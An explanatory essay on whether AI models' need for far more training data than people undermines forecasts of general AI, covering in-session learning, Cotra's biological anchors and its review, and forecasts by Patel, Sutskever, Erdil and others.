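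### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters usually don't change while people use it, so anything it learns from a user has to stay in its input or in files it can read later.

Models can learn quickly within a session. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a leading model that is shown a software project's own conventions will follow them for the rest of the session. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence, though the model's score depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning the software kept.

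Long jobs produce more material than fits in a model's input. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models worked as agents training other models in a contest that lasted more than two days. Whenever an agent's input filled up, the software replaced it with a summary. An agent can carry on from a summary, but it loses any detail that didn't seem important at the time.

Another approach is to write the knowledge down. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes an agent that handles requests from simulated users and reads its workplace's rules from files called skills, loading the one for each kind of request as needed. A firm could teach such an agent a new refund policy by editing one file, without retraining it. This is faster than training most employees, but it works only for knowledge that somebody can put into words, so it would help much less with sensing when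 a client is about to leave.

A firm can also change a model's parameters. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that companies can train a capable open model for their own needs with a fraction of the resources that leading AI companies use. Foody runs Mercor, which sells this service, and gives no figures in the piece for how much data a typical firm would need.

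*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats continual learning as unsolved for work that is hard to simulate or check. It suggests that a solution would need a learned model of the environment, for simulated practice, and a way to move knowledge from the input into the parameters. Such a system might learn from few real experiences, but it would use far more computation on each one. A reader replied that both components seem to exist already, but that no language model uses anything like them in practice.

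Deployed models can learn some things as fast as people within a session, and can keep written knowledge between sessions. None of these results measures whether a model improves over months in the same job, as a good employee does. Waymo's recurring trouble with construction zones is a discouraging sign.

### Is the need for so much data a real limit?

Patel thinks the demand for expert data reveals a serious weakness. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example in recent years, and thinks they have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. As evidence, he cites an estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but those answers don't reveal the methods used to train it, so catching up this quickly suggests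 that data matters more than methods. The inference isn't conclusive, because methods also spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, describes the same process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To improve a model in one niche of healthcare or finance, developers may have to find or generate a lot of data and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments. Ng agrees that people generalise far better from much less data, but he still expects this piecemeal work to drive rapid progress.

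Some training carries over from one field to another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a model on ordinary chat requests, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 76.4 with 1,000 requests, but only to 79.2 with 5,000. The quality of its open-ended answers kept improving, from 34.8 with 1,000 requests to 61.2 with 5,000, although the larger set also came with more training. This fits the idea that a little practice can bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining, while skills that are harder to check continue to need more data.

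Patel himself gives the main reply to his argument, which is economic. Much of what accountants, analysts and programmers do is common to thousands of workplaces, so even expensive data for it can pay for itself. He takes AI companies' fast-growing revenue as a sign that these common tasks are worth an enormous amount, even if models never learn as efficiently as people.

We don't know how much work is common enough. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 benchmarks covered only 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs, or about 5%. They covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor profits from demand for new tests, and a model may be able to do a task that no public benchmark covers. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers had started with the work that is easiest to check.

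Patel thinks the answer varies by job. Some jobs are so predictable that older technology had already automated much of them, while others bring unfamiliar problems every day. He puts software engineering in the second group. In June 2026, he said he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028, largely because AI will make their work more valuable.

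## How has the argument shaped forecasts of advanced AI?

One of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s used human learning as a benchmark. In a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would become affordable to train. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Cotra's central estimate was about 2050. Other forecasters agree that machines learn much less efficiently than people, but their dates range from the next year or two to well after 2032.

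### How the report used human learning

Cotra compared the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation a large project could afford each year. Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so she made several estimates from biology, called anchors, and took a weighted average.

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a machine takes about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and age 32, as Epoch AI explains. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a brain performs roughly 3 × 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as an addition) in a human lifetime. GPT-3 had used about that much computation in training by 2020, and it was far from matching an adult. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about 10^28 operations. She still gave the anchor a weight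 of only 5%, because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

Three other anchors assumed a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain but needs data the way artificial networks do:

training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

Cotra estimated the number of data points from a scaling law, in which larger networks need more data. The effective horizon length is how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A learner predicting the next word finds out almost at once, while one running a company might need months or years. Three anchors used short, medium and long horizons respectively. A further anchor assumed a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but with each data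 point lasting several years.

The assumed horizon moves the date, because a longer horizon means more computation and therefore a longer wait:

extra years = log(increase in computation needed) / log(yearly growth in effective computation)

Effective computation counts both the amount of computing power and how well the algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, a thousandfold longer horizon adds 5.4 years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the computation needed by about 32 million and adds 13.5 years. Cotra's report therefore treated slow learning as a delay that growing computing power would eventually overcome, whereas the efficiency argument usually treats it as a barrier.

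### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected forecasts based on how much computation the brain uses. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is weak evidence of how much the other needs. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for 2010–2020. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to use a method to which Cotra's numbers didn't apply. He also suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

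The same objection applies to the efficiency argument. If a machine learns differently from a person, the number of examples a person needs is a poor guide to when the machine will have the skill.

Cotra had allowed for new methods. Her report said that its central estimate could be useful even if transformative AI came from a path other than the one she modeled, because someone would probably take a cheaper path if it became available first. On this reading, the forecast is a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take to arrive, but only if the path she modeled would eventually work, which Yudkowsky doubted.

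### One wrong number

Alexander found that most of the report's assumptions had held up well, and that its largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match Krizhevsky's 2012 network halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She expected slower progress on a transformative model and assumed about 30% a year, but the measured rate for leading models was about 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements.

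The table shows how much this matters. The growth rates come from the review, and the waits assume steady growth.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | 22 | 12 |
| Years added by a one-year horizon instead of one second | 13.5 | 7.3 |

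A 2023 update of the model by Tom Davidson gave 2043. In 2025, John Crox put the measured rates into it and got 2030.

The assumed horizons turned out to matter less. The shortest horizon was wrong, since models could already do tasks that take people hours, and Alexander thought AGI was unlikely to need a horizon of years. But the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

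Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky was mixed. No new method of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by early 2026. But Alexander thought Yudkowsky was about right to argue that AGI would probably arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or someone would find something better.

The error is a warning for anyone who relies on the persistence claim, because the size of a gap today doesn't show how fast it is closing. But it isn't direct evidence about how much data algorithms need, because an algorithm can need a third as much computation as its predecessor and still need just as many examples.

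### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

In 2025 the writer Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, with at least human data efficiency, and argued that nothing less could plausibly automate all human labour. Human data efficiency is therefore necessary for AGI by definition, but the claim about labour is empirical. Bouchard supported that claim by arguing that new situations arise all the time, so a system that copes badly with them will keep failing. Bouchard expected systems that couldn't fully handle a routine job like driving to do even worse at science or journalism.

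A critic replied that AI's speed and low cost can make up for being worse than people at many things. It might, for example, read every mathematics paper and combine old results into new ones. Bouchard answered that models were only helping mathematicians search the literature, but that a model which read the literature and came up with new proofs would count as having a novel idea. Patel reports that, about a year later, AI had produced hundreds of important results in mathematics and computer science and had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This removes one of the reasons for Bouchard's forecast, but doesn't refute it, because the forecast runs to 2032 and concerns much more than mathematics. Still, a forecast below 0.1% leaves almost no room for any of its reasons to be wrong.

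Steven Byrnes also thinks today's methods will fall short, but he sees the brain as evidence that a much better learning algorithm exists. He thinks human-level AI using it might need only one gaming GPU. Byrnes has also guessed that developers would need 10 to 100 full training runs to get the settings right, or only 10 to 100 times the computation of the lifetime anchor. A reader who applied this estimate to Cotra's charts got a 50% chance by about 2035. So a large gap between human and AI learning efficiency can shorten a forecast if it means there is an undiscovered algorithm that needs little computation.

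Others expect ordinary methods to be enough, a view found in Greenblatt's writing and in the LessWrong essay arguing that most of the gap disappears. Greenblatt thinks companies will make up for AI's slow learning with practice environments, extra computation when feedback is scarce, and far more data than any person gets. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. In June 2025, his median date for dramatic change was roughly 2032.

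Greenblatt also considered what would happen if the gap closed completely. He expected that companies would soon be using about 10^27 operations in a training run. If a machine learned as efficiently as a person and used no more computation than a brain, that would be enough for over 3,000 human lifetimes of learning. He concluded that such a machine would almost immediately be vastly superhuman. The jump would be smaller if human-level efficiency required much more computation than a brain uses.

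### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build Krizhevsky's network and co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that the most fundamental problem with current models was that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

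Sutskever found it plausible that evolution explains the difference for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He inferred that people probably have a better general way of learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because programming may draw on older abilities, such as language and planning.

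Sutskever also thought that teenagers learn to drive quickly because they can tell how well they are doing without a teacher scoring them. A model with a similar sense of its own progress could learn from an attempt before finishing it. He said this would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he didn't think it was the whole answer.

Sutskever was optimistic that machines could learn better, since people show that it is possible. His one reservation was that neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case human-level learning would need more computing power. He runs Safe Superintelligence, which is betting on finding a better way to generalise, so he has a stake in the claim that the current approach will peter out. He didn't say when that would happen and allowed for continued improvement, so the progress of 2026 doesn't settle whether he was right.

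### How Patel changed his mind

Patel's forecasts are useful because he has written down his reasons several times. In the June 2025 essay, he described spending perhaps over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, and rated the results about five out of ten. His main complaint was that models don't improve with practice. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method that would never teach anyone to play.

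He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. For the 2032 forecast, his example was an AI video editor that understood his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. Once AI could learn this way, he expected very rapid change, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

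Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, questioned whether it makes sense to expect human-like AI soon while being enthusiastic about training models on one checkable skill after another. His reasoning was that if models could soon learn on the job, this training would become pointless. But a company that expects human-like AI soon could still sensibly pay for the training, either to earn back its cost in the meantime or to help automate the research that produces a better learner.

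*The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) describes AI companies' plan for jobs full of unfamiliar problems. The companies would first automate AI research, and the automated researchers would then solve sample efficiency. It leaves open whether machines that learn so inefficiently could do that research.

On 13 November 2026, Patel answered that they probably could. He now thought "we're only a couple of years away" from AI as good as the best human AI researchers, and possibly only a couple of months. AI's rapid progress in mathematics had impressed him most. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

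Patel also argued that AI research suits these models even better than mathematics. Much of it is trying many ideas and keeping those that work, which rewards "incredible persistence and a superhuman capacity to connect ideas". The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies want training methods that work and don't need a deep theory of why. He gave the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

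Patel's third reason was that AI was already speeding up its own development. The independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Patel quoted METR, which attributed the "majority of this acceleration" to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. He also cited Anthropic's own report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

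METR's estimate is strong evidence that inefficient learners can speed up AI research, because these models were helping with real projects at a leading company. It is weaker evidence that they can take over that research entirely, because it covers progress on well-specified tasks and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A doubling also doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing.

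Patel still thought that models don't learn well, the weakness he had identified in June 2025. In his reply to objections on 24 November, he said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he had changed his mind about whether people would have to fix this weakness before AI could make rapid progress.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Three days later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the same question on the podcast. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

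The faster forecasts assume that AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power and little new real-world data could keep making one another more productive through many rounds of improvement. Erdil thought the evidence for such a long feedback loop was too weak to make it likely within three years. This objection had little to do with human learning. Kokotajlo expected AI research to be fully automated soon, probably in 2027, and thought limitations such as data inefficiency would then "melt away relatively quickly".

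Erdil was optimistic about several skills that people have used as examples of machines learning slowly. Erdil expected that by the end of 2027, AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So someone can expect machines to gain these skills soon and still expect a long wait for full automation.

### Weighing the gap with Bayes' rule

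Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Let "soon" mean that machines gain a skill within some chosen period:

new chance of soon = (chance of soon × how often soon-gained skills show the evidence) / (how often all skills show the evidence)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that machines will soon have a skill, then learns that people need far fewer examples. Imagine that 90% of the skills machines soon gained had shown such a gap beforehand, compared with 98% of the rest. These numbers are purely illustrative. The new chance is

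(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.98) = 0.36 / 0.948 ≈ 38%

The gap hardly changes the forecast, because it is common in both groups. Now suppose the evidence is a gap with no substitute data, such as self-play or a large archive, and that it appears in 30% of the soon-gained skills and 80% of the rest. The new chance is

(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 20%

The table adds two more cases, also with made-up numbers.

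| Evidence | Soon-gained skills that show it | Other skills that show it | A 40% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap | 90% | 98% | 38% |
| No gap | 10% | 2% | 77% |
| A gap with no substitute data | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| The same, when forecasters often miss substitutes | 60% | 80% | 33% |

The second row shows that learning efficiency can still be informative. If a machine learned a skill from as few examples as a person needs, that would be strong evidence that AI was close to mastering it, but this would rarely happen.

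The last row matters because forecasters have to judge in advance whether a substitute exists. Geman and colleagues and Moore would both have reported a gap with no good substitute, but the internet later provided one. If forecasters often make this mistake, their judgment that no substitute exists is weaker evidence than it seems.

The historical record overrepresents skills that machines now have, so we can't take the true percentages directly from it. Forecasters should also avoid counting the learning gap between humans and machines twice. Anyone whose 40% estimate already accounts for slow learning has no reason to lower it again on hearing that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours.

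### Narrow skills and general ability

The best defence of the efficiency argument is that its failures concern narrow skills. Developers could find millions of Go games or hours of speech because they knew in advance which skill they wanted. General ability includes handling tasks that nobody prepared for, so no existing dataset covers them. If being general means learning any new job quickly, efficient learning is part of the skill. Sutskever describes superintelligence in nearly this way, as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

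This defence explains why success at Go or transcription is weak evidence of general ability. But like ARC Prize's definition of AGI, it is little help in predicting when AI could do most existing jobs. Language models are also much less narrow than a Go program, and they now learn quickly in some unfamiliar settings, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3. Still, an AI that can't learn an employer's preferences over several months lacks an ability that matters in many jobs.

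The main reply is that AI may automate AI research first. It grants that general ability requires efficient learning and attacks the persistence claim instead:

1. AI research is a fairly narrow skill, with plenty of results that a computer can check.
2. Machines can therefore become good at it through massive practice, as they did in mathematics.
3. Automated researchers make AI progress much faster.
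4. One of the things they discover is how to learn efficiently, which brains show to be possible.

If all four steps hold, a machine that learns slowly could produce one that learns quickly. Only the first machine would then have to succeed by slow learning, so past successes with narrow skills would support a forecast that general AI will arrive soon.

Each step is open to doubt. The AI researcher Cindy Wu challenged the first, arguing that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second measure would make learning efficiency a direct target for automated research. But training on it could still produce a system that is good at new games and little else, which is the problem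 Wu has in mind.

Another worry is that better models depend on expert data from outside AI research. Patel paid for a study of how pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating more of it. AI researchers can do this without being experts in medicine or law, so automated ones might do it too. The study used public data sets and covered only pretraining, while companies buy expert examples for later stages of training.

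Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Easier experiments could help enormously if finding an efficient learner takes thousands of small improvements, but may help only a little if it takes a rare new idea.

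Even an efficient learner might need years of contact with the real world. Knowing how to run a hospital or manage a client comes partly from dealing with problems that don't exist in a data centre. Some of those problems unfold slowly, and running more copies of the learner wouldn't speed them up.

The reply therefore shows that slow learning alone doesn't justify forecasting a long wait for general AI, though it doesn't establish that general AI is close. A forecaster would also have to explain why automated research would fail to fix the problem. Among the forecasters here, Erdil and Lambert come closest to giving such an explanation, and both base it on the limits of automated research rather than on how few examples a person needs.
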